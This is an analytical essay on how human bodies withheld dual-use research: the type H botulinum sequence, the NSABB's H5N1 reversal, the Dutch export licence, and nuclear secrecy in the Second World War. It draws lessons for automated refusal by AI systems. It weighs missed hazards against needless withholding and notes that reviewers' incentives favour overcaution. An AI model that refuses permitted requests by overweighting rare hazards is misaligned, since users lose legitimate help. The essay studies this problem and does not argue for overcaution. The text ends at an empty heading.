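# Human review bodies that withheld dual-use findings, and what they teach about automated refusal

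## What does it mean to withhold a dual-use finding?

A dual-use finding is a research result with legitimate uses that someone could also use to cause serious harm. Withholding it means keeping all or part of it from people who would otherwise have received it. Officials, editors and scientific advisers have made that choice about nuclear physics, cryptography and biology for about eighty years, and AI companies now leave a similar choice to software, which answers some technical questions and declines others. The debate over withholding research in the life sciences dates largely from the early 2000s. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, lists several papers that set it off, including one that showed how to make poliovirus from sequence data and mail-order supplies and another that modelled an attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. In 2004, on the National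 Research Council's recommendation, the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on such cases.

A later case shows the choices more fully. In October 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism had produced a form of botulinum toxin nobody had described before. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. Scientists then recognised seven types, A to G, and doctors had antitoxins for all of them. The team named the new one type H and found that the available antitoxins did not stop it. The toxin's gene sequence would have helped other laboratories build diagnostic tests and develop a treatment, but it might also have helped someone make a poison with no antidote.

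Arnon's team could have published everything, including the gene sequence, which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to deposit in a public database. They could have used redaction, publishing the work with selected details removed. They could have added controlled access, giving the missing details only to people whose identity and need someone had checked. Or they could have suppressed the result, permanently or temporarily. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had been through a similar dispute over bird flu, would have waited for an antitoxin. "Why rush now?" he asked Branswell, a reporter writing in *Scientific American*. One of the journal's referees also wanted to wait a year or two and then print the sequence, because a paper without it offered little to medicine or biodefence.

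The team chose redaction and the editors agreed. Redaction was Arnon's own idea, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom from Deadly Toxin* (2014). The department had first told reporters that federal agencies were behind it, but later withdrew the claim. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) confirmed on the government's behalf that the government had not recommended withholding the sequence. The editors expected the team to share strains and data with reputable laboratories, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which first asked for the strain in 2011, did not receive it until January 2014, NPR reported. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence, pointing out that even part of it would improve diagnostic tests, but received nothing.

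In June 2015 researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, who had obtained the strain, reported that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cell culture, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service. They also found that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the early results, had already released the sequence in December 2014. Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, guessed that the Californians had tested a weaker antitoxin from a military programme. The Californians' alarm still had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise reference toxins.

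*Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) commended the journal for acting responsibly. Paul Keim, who co-wrote the editorial and had chaired the NSABB, still approved of the redaction in 2015, but objected that the team could have sent the sequence in confidence to qualified laboratories, which later had to determine it again. That distinction seems right. Keeping the sequence out of a public database was defensible on the evidence of 2013, but keeping the strain and the sequence from the laboratories best able to test the antitoxins delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked.

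### The five steps

Arnon and the editors improvised, but they followed the same steps that formal systems write into rules. Something triggers a review, someone assesses harm and benefit, someone decides, part of the finding may be released, and someone may later revise the decision. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes a version of each step. It applies well before publication, by controlling which research the government funds, and it replaces the earlier policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC). The NSABB defined DURC as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel.

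A trigger picks out the few cases worth examining. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must state in writing whether their project could have serious consequences for society through any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or disrupting a vaccine's protection. The later steps depend on researchers noticing these risks. Many studies have found that few practising scientists are alert to the destructive potential of their own work, according to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*. Researchers who judge their own projects also have a conflict of interest. Journals catch some of what researchers miss, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that only a minority of life-science journals have a written policy for dual-use risks.

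Assessing the danger is the hard part, because it depends on what people already know. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest asking how much capacity for harm a finding adds to what is already widely available, and how much it helps people with good intentions compared with people with bad ones. If a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover deserves the most caution. Under the 2026 policy, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five members make the first assessment.

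Reviewers often make recommendations but not the final decision. The policy tells funding agencies to create a single national review body, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The agency then decides whether to fund the work. The NSABB is also limited to advising. Under *42 U.S.C. § 283r*, it provides federal agencies with "technical advice, guidance, or recommendations."

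Partial release covers redaction, delay and controlled access. In the 2026 policy it takes the form of a mitigation plan, under which researchers change the experiment or accept safeguards, including telling journals before they submit a manuscript. American rules leave little room for partial release of results that already exist. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a 1985 presidential directive offered only open publication or classification, unless the government invokes export controls. The NSABB encountered this problem when it recommended redacting two H5N1 bird-flu papers and then learned that redaction was not feasible. Recent proposals try to fill this gap. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends agreed criteria for redaction or delay, and secure platforms that give vetted researchers access and record who viewed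 what.

Revision means reopening a decision when the facts change. The editors who withheld the botulinum toxin sequence intended to do this from the start. In CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, said the sequence "wouldn't be withheld forever". The editors planned to publish it once an antitoxin existed, but Casadevall and colleagues were still asking who would have access in the meantime and whether the withholding had an end date. Keim later proposed a sunset clause, or a neutral third party to hold the data. The 2026 policy requires institutions to review each mitigation plan at least once a year, and the White House science office to review the policy itself at least every four years.

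### The two errors

A reviewer can err by releasing a finding that enables serious harm (a missed hazard) or by withholding one that would have done no serious harm (needless withholding). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so any system for withholding findings reflects a judgment, stated or not, about how bad each error is.

Simple arithmetic makes that view explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is hazardous, *M* the net harm of a missed hazard and *N* the harm of needless withholding. The expected harm is *pM* from releasing the finding and (1 − *p*)*N* from withholding it, so withholding is better when *p* is greater than *N*/(*N* + *M*). If a missed hazard would be 99 times as harmful as needless withholding, a reviewer should withhold anything with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. If the same reviewer sees only a tenth of the harm of needless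 withholding, the threshold drops to about 0.1%, and the reviewer withholds many more harmless findings.

Reviewers tend to see only part of that loss. An attack that drew on a published paper would bring investigators, headlines and blame. When a reviewer withholds a harmless finding, nobody develops the tests or runs the experiments that would have used it, and the loss is spread among people who may not know what they missed. They cannot easily complain, and they cannot show that the finding was harmless without seeing it. Reviewers also get little feedback when they are right to withhold, because a prevented attack looks the same as one nobody was planning. Hazards they miss can also stay hidden if nobody traces the harm back to the publication. The botulinum case is unusual because the CDC eventually obtained the strain and could check.

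Incentives also favor caution. Leonard Smith, an Army scientist and a friend of Arnon's, told NPR that Arnon did not want to be accused of releasing information that later harmed the country. Under the 2026 policy, the national review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' "no concern" declarations each year, and a researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy has no matching penalty for excess caution or audit of the proposals that reviewers turned down.

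### Who decides, and with what force

Automated refusal happens when software declines to give an answer without a person judging the case. Companies that run current AI systems write a policy, train the model to decline certain requests, and often add a separate classifier that blocks some questions or draft answers. Many of these rules work by topic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead proposes a guardrail that estimates how likely an answer is to lead to harm and refuses above a set limit. This guardrail, part of a design called Scientist AI, could also pass ambiguous cases to people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that compares the probability of a harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the increase reaches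 the limit. The designers have to define the harm. The rule also assumes that silence is the safe default, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis. Type H was one of those cases. The 2026 paper's safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse by people, which is the central worry about dual-use findings.

The table compares an AI system with five older kinds of reviewer, as they work in the United States. In the row on DNA suppliers, a "sequence of concern" is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In the last row, "trusted access" is a programme under which an AI company refuses fewer requests from users it has vetted.

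| Reviewer | Who decides | Standard | Legal force | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board (NSABB) | Up to 25 voting members, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* | Risk of direct misuse, weighed against benefit | Advice only | No formal route; the government can ask the board to look again |
| Classification office | Authorised officials, then staff who apply their rulings | Whether disclosure could damage national security | Binds officials and contractors; some disclosures are crimes | Holders of the information can challenge a marking; outsiders can request declassification |
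| Export licensing office | Licensing officers, who consult other departments | Whether a control list covers the item or data, and the risk posed by the recipient | Compulsory licence, with civil and criminal penalties | Mainly within the department; little access to courts |
| Prepublication reviewer | The agency that employs or once employed the author | Whether the text contains classified information | A secrecy agreement that courts enforce | Within the agency, then in court |
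| DNA supplier | The company's screening software and staff | Match to a sequence of concern; legitimacy of the customer | Mostly the seller's right to decline an order, under government guidance | No common procedure; the customer can send more evidence or try another supplier |
| AI system | Software applying the company's policy | The company's rules or a risk score | The company's terms of service | Varies by company; the user can rephrase, complain or seek trusted access |

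Only the government reviewers can impose prior restraint, a government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication. That power carries legal duties, which is partly why classification, licensing and prepublication review have formal appeals. When a DNA supplier or an AI company refuses a request, it is declining to serve a customer, and its refusal binds nobody else. A determined customer can try a competitor, so the refusal may prevent less harm than a government order would. A legitimate researcher can also go elsewhere, but has fewer formal rights if every supplier refuses.

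### When a precedent is comparable

These reviewers differ enough that a success or failure in one field may be weak evidence about another. A precedent is a useful guide to a new case when the information, the uncertainty and the consequences of error are all similar.

How much withholding information prevents harm depends on what else a person would need to cause it. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Secrecy about bomb design therefore worked alongside scarce materials and the need for large factories, so its record is weaker evidence about knowledge that is dangerous by itself. A journal reviews new results, while a chatbot mostly explains and combines published material, so the effect of a chatbot's refusal often depends on how much time or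 skill the answer would have saved.

Wider access to a finding can resolve some uncertainties about its risk but not others. In 2013 nobody knew whether better antitoxins would stop type H, and research by more laboratories could have settled that quickly, but it could not have shown Arnon whether anyone meant to use the toxin as a weapon. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating the hazard does more harm than overestimating it, but they add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable. The case for complete secrecy is therefore weaker when wider access would provide that information.

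The limit in the arithmetic above depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. For type H, Lewis and colleagues judge the worst case to be a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. They compare it with a 2001 Australian experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The same change to smallpox, a related virus, might produce a disease that escapes the vaccine, and they consider its deliberate release a threat to civilisation. A reviewer who thought the two findings equally likely to lead to harm would still have good reason to publish the type H finding and withhold the mousepox one.

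Few precedents for withholding in biology meet these conditions, because the field's journals have almost always published dual-use findings. Casadevall and colleagues knew of no life-science paper redacted for security reasons before type H, and the disputed papers on H5N1, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox all appeared. Most experience of long-term withholding comes from nuclear weapons and cryptography, where the information and the people likely to misuse it were different.

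## How did the US biosecurity board judge the H5N1 papers?

Two years before the type H papers, two studies of H5N1 bird flu were nearly published with their methods removed. H5N1 devastates poultry but rarely infects people. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, and nearly all had caught it from birds. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to find out. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered a wild H5N1 virus and let it adapt in ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research, until it spread between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team, at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, got a similar result with a milder flu virus that carried an altered H5N1 gene. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent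 his to *Nature*.

Fouchier caused alarm when he told a conference that the result was "very bad news" and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the manuscripts reached the White House national security staff, who took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice. The board could not stop publication or order changes, as Epstein notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

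The board also became involved late. An NIH panel had named this kind of research a priority in 2006. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel had looked closely at laboratory safety but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface". By the autumn of 2011 the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced his result, so the board could affect only how much detail was published.

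### From redaction to publication

Eight board members began receiving the manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined, and over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would receive. The board had never before recommended such a restriction. In 2005 it had cleared two papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic virus. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later told Scientific American that he had some regrets about that decision.

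Board members explained their reasoning in a January article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They thought the potential harm of publishing in full was unusually large and outweighed the benefit. Much of the benefit lay in the warning that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which the journals could print without the methods. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first saw redaction as a slippery slope but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could withdraw the details once they were published.

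The government adopted the recommendation in December. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the government find a way to send the full papers to people who needed them. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended it several weeks later, and it lasted a year. The moratorium covered only laboratory work. The journals decided for themselves to hold the papers back.

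On 16 and 17 February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction would not work. Nobody had a system for sending the details confidentially to laboratories in many countries. Some participants added that the methods were familiar, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the authors had removed. The group preferred full publication, after a delay to review laboratory safety and explain the research to the public. Keim and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the work, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

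The argument about familiar methods is weaker than it sounds, because if specialists could fill in the gaps, redaction would barely have hindered flu laboratories but would still have hindered less skilled people. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the meeting was likely to lean against restrictions anyway, because scientists dominated it and the WHO had a fragile virus-sharing agreement to protect.

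The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session at the NIH. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence. They then questioned both authors, heard from flu specialists and received a classified briefing from security officials. All 18 members who voted recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after he made some scientific clarifications.

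The board's recommendation to publish also required that Fouchier's paper not include additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) took this as a likely reference to another mutation, which Fouchier had described at the meeting but left out of his manuscript.

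Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, and Francis Collins, the NIH director, accepted both recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

### The test and the split

In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), board members supported unrestricted communication of a finding unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk to public health and safety, or the risks of misuse were so great that no benefit could justify them.

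As written, neither part weighs benefits against risks. Reviewers do that with a separate chart, which the NSABB printed in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). They list the risks, then ask whether the danger is great enough to rule out publication whatever the benefits. For that, the harm must be severe, threaten large populations and be possible soon; countermeasures must be missing or inadequate; and misuse must require little further information, little expertise and only easily obtained materials. If a finding doesn't meet all these conditions, reviewers use their professional judgment to compare its risks and benefits.

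The table sets out the reasons that the two groups gave in March.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the data soon? | No. The mutations did not appear to produce viruses both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. | Yes, for Fouchier's paper. His viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the wild strain. |
| Would the data help public health? | Possibly. They could improve surveillance in birds, pigs and people, and guide the choice of strains for vaccines. | Probably not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and attention to these mutations could distract from more important ones. |
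| How much did international cooperation matter? | A great deal. Other countries might think the United States was withholding health information. | It was essential, but sharing these data was unlikely to bring its full benefit in the near term. |

The disagreement about misuse was partly factual. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die, but some died when researchers put the virus directly into their airways. Bruce Alberts, editor of *Science*, stressed this point in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) and added that the fatal doses were extremely high. These results seemed to support the majority's view that the virus was not both lethal and airborne.

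However, the board later wrote in the NSABB draft report that the wild virus also killed ferrets only when researchers placed it in the windpipe or nose. The ferrets' survival therefore did not show that the new virus was milder than its parent, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, told Scientific American that he had seen no data to convince him that the mutants were any less virulent than the wild strains.

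The minority seems to have had the stronger argument, but the experiments could not settle it. Participants at the WHO meeting noted that the studies were not designed to measure how lethal or transmissible the viruses were, and results in ferrets may not hold in people. Further tests on the viruses might have narrowed the disagreement, but the moratorium had stopped them. The board did not split this way over Kawaoka's paper, because he had started with a less virulent strain and even the minority thought his data would be harder to misuse.

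The dispute over benefits was different because it concerned what surveillance laboratories would do with the data in the future. In November 2012, the board wrote in retrospect that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". That describes the dispute over benefits well, but it is less true of the dispute over lethality, which better evidence could have settled.

### Why the board reversed itself

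In November 2011 the board unanimously favoured redacting both papers, but four months later it recommended publishing them. To explain the change, people involved have cited new data, clearer manuscripts, the lack of any way to control access, and fear of damaging international cooperation.

New data made the benefits look larger. The board saw unpublished findings on H5N1 in the wild, and Kawaoka told CIDRAP News that his team had explained how few mutations the circulating viruses needed to start spreading between ferrets. If natural strains were that close to spreading, laboratories had more reason to know which changes to look for. But outsiders could not check these findings at the time, and Relman complained that he had too little time to assess data that had not been peer reviewed.

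The clearer manuscripts made the danger look smaller. Fouchier now stated explicitly that the airborne virus had not killed ferrets, which many people had not understood from his earlier descriptions. The correction was useful, but the comparison with the wild virus limits how reassuring it could be.

The lack of controlled access probably mattered more than either. Collins told the March meeting that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly, so the members had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials had found they "couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency was willing to take it on. Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access.

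A member could change their vote for this reason without changing their view of the danger. The more harm needless withholding does, the more probable a hazard must be to justify withholding. That harm was small while the board expected flu laboratories to get the details privately, but it grew without that channel because withholding then kept the details from those laboratories too. If the harm becomes ten times as large, for example, a required probability of 1% rises to about 9%.

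Concern about cooperation had a similar effect. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks supplied viruses to researchers elsewhere, and in 2011 the WHO's member states had adopted an agreement on sharing the viruses and the resulting benefits, after years of difficult negotiation. Scientific American reported that officials in countries such as Indonesia took redacting the papers to mean withholding information from them. Redaction would have damaged trust even if the details turned out to be useless for surveillance.

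The split vote suggests how much each explanation mattered. The practical and diplomatic obstacles to redaction applied to both papers, yet six members voted to suppress Fouchier's and publish the other. The danger of Fouchier's virus decided the matter for them. The other 12 may have relied more on the obstacles, since Keim said that even they were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. Nobody knows how many of them would have chosen redaction if it had been available, and Keim would not say how he voted.

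### Osterholm's complaint

Osterholm, who voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, believed the NIH had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. He objected in a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, and the letter leaked in April. Maher covered it for *Nature* in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The fullest account is CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), although Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

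Osterholm wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research and had a stake in the result. He wrote that nobody involved in frontline H5N1 surveillance spoke, and that specialists at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would change little in affected countries without major new resources. He also called the security briefing useless, partly because it ignored the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

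Patterson rejected the charge on 25 April, in a letter that CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) describes. She wrote that members had received the draft agenda on 21 March and that she could find no comments on it from Osterholm and no suggestions of other experts to invite. She said an official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control. She added that the board's members were themselves impartial experts, that most of them had judged that the data did not immediately enable misuse, and that many had told her the security briefing was thorough.

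Patterson answered the accusation of intent better than the complaint about missing evidence. Osterholm's failure to comment on the agenda does not show that it was balanced, and two officials are a poor substitute for the field staff whose work the data were supposed to improve. The board's impartiality was also open to question, because the NIH had funded both studies, managed the board, and funded research by scientists on the board. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, told Scientific American that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

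These ties make the vote weaker evidence about the danger than a vote by people without them would have been, though they don't show that the majority was wrong. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, recalls that leaks and mistaken reports damaged the board's credibility, and that members could not correct them because they were sworn to confidentiality. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget and could convene itself. Under her proposal, the agency that had funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it.

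### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had a legal power that the NSABB lacked. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export permit (CIDRAP News, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export permit as the only instrument available, according to a presentation hosted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021).

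In mid-April Fouchier said that he would submit his revised paper without the export licence that the Dutch government demanded. By 20 April the US government had dropped its objections, and the Dutch demand was the main official obstacle left, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) shows. Fouchier might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he had published without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence before the end of the month. *Science* then published the paper.

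Erasmus Medical Center challenged the Dutch government's export permit requirement in court as a matter of principle. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Under the ruling, similar Dutch studies would also have needed a permit. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should not have taken up the case, because Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it. The appeal court did not decide whether the government could require a permit for this kind of research.

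### How the decision fared

The majority expected the published mutations to help surveillance but said that more research would have to confirm this. The benefit is hard to measure because a list of mutations helps only if laboratories sequence enough viruses, recognise a dangerous change and act on it in time, and they might learn of the same change from other research. Fouchier and Kawaoka found different sets of mutations, which gives some support to the minority's concern that a natural virus could adapt to mammals through other mutations. It also means that a strain without the published mutations is not necessarily safe.

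Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because misuse can stay hidden and people with the necessary skill may not have wanted to cause harm. The minority had warned that the data would make misuse possible in the near term, which could be true even if nobody tried. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014 in response to accidents at federal laboratories. Epstein notes that those accidents did not involve engineered pandemic viruses.

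The type H botulinum case gives a clearer result, because any qualified laboratory with the strain could test the reason for withholding the sequence. At a meeting in May 2012, government representatives asked Arnon for the strain. That September Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at the NIH, wrote that he would "declare defeat" if the talks remained unproductive, according to emails NPR obtained. Meanwhile, Arnon's team deleted emails that might reveal the sequence and kept it off computer hard drives, and Arnon worried that someone could demand it under California's public records law.

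The sequence became public only after early CDC tests had shown that existing antitoxin worked. Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained why the antitoxin worked in GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). One part of the toxin cuts a protein in nerve cells, and the immune system recognises a larger part. The cutting part resembled type F, but the larger part closely resembled type A, so antibodies against type A could neutralise the toxin.

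Controlled access was also more practical for the toxin than for the flu data. A few specialist laboratories could test the antitoxins, and federal rules on dangerous agents already governed how they received the strain, as Keim noted in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*, according to CIDRAP. The flu data were meant for surveillance laboratories around the world, which no single government could vet or supervise. Secrecy about the toxin could also end once an antitoxin worked, but no similar end point was foreseeable for the H5N1 papers. In November 2012 the NSABB still considered the available countermeasures inadequate for a widespread outbreak, so waiting for better ones could have kept the data from flu laboratories for years.

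## Did secrecy about nuclear findings work?

The NSABB gave up on redaction after four months, but nuclear physicists kept important results out of print for years. Historians have since read German and Soviet records of what rival scientists knew, so they can roughly estimate how much the silence hindered those rivals.

### The physicists' silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He realised that if a particle striking an atom released two more particles, each of those could strike another atom, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain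 reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction because he thought it unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions because the hazard was so large.

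By mid-March experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. This early form of controlled access nearly worked. Prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

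Joliot refused, and one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the plan. He cabled that an American news service had already reported similar work, though Szilard replied that the reported work was harmless. The French team later recalled other reasons. They expected someone else to publish, they needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and as far as they knew only two refugees were behind the proposal. They also thought a bomb was many years away. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, both of which began official research.

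The outbreak of war in September 1939 silenced British, French and German physicists, but American journals kept publishing. Szilard held back his own calculations, which suggested that a reactor could work. When promised government money failed to arrive in the spring of 1940, he warned the White House, in a letter he drafted for Albert Einstein, that he would publish them unless it paid, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*.

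In late May 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed neptunium, the first step towards that element. They hadn't connected their work with fission.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review committee under the National Research Council. Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a small subcommittee, and he told the editors whether to publish. The committee had no legal power. To make withholding papers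 easier to accept, Breit told editors that he expected them to appear eventually, with their original dates. APS News (2024) describes one on plutonium that was submitted in January 1941 and published in 1946.

Smyth calls the committee very successful at preventing publication, but adds that most physicists soon left for war work and the flow of papers almost stopped. The committee therefore had an easier job than its record suggests.

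### The graphite figure

The strongest argument for the physicists' silence concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water does this well but was scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get, but nobody knew how many neutrons carbon absorbed. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and by Szilard's account Fermi "really lost his temper". George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, now asked Fermi to keep quiet.

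In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, measured a much higher neutron absorption for graphite than the unpublished American figure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Weart argued that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's best-known physicist, also blamed Bothe's measurement for the choice, though he had an interest in attributing the whole project's failure to one colleague.

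*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects this account, drawing on translations of 13 German reports and recalculations of the wartime measurements with modern values. Bothe's graphite came from the best German supplier, but it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and would have been impractical as a moderator. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen identified the boron within months. In February 1942 an army review acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

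Germany's supply of American petroleum coke, the raw material for the best graphite, stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that remained. The Americans also struggled with impurities and seriously considered other moderators. In 1942 they found unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and used the highest wartime priority to get enough graphite made.

The American figure would still have been useful to the Germans in 1940. Fermi and Anderson's value for how readily pure carbon absorbs neutrons was 3.0 millibarns, and Bothe's was 7.5. A gap that large would have suggested that Bothe's sample was contaminated. But Hanle reported the contamination in April 1941, and the news did not help because Germany could not get purer graphite. The silence may have deprived the Germans of several months in which to look for a better supply, but it probably was not the reason they failed to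 build a reactor.

The silence also kept the figure from friendly scientists. Weart notes that British physicists followed the French in preferring heavy water and thought carbon was an unlikely choice. German secrecy may have hidden as much from Bothe as American secrecy did. The German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. Park and colleagues calculate that with that finding and a better value for one other quantity, Bothe could have reached almost the same figure for carbon as the Manhattan Project used.

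### What the silence gave away

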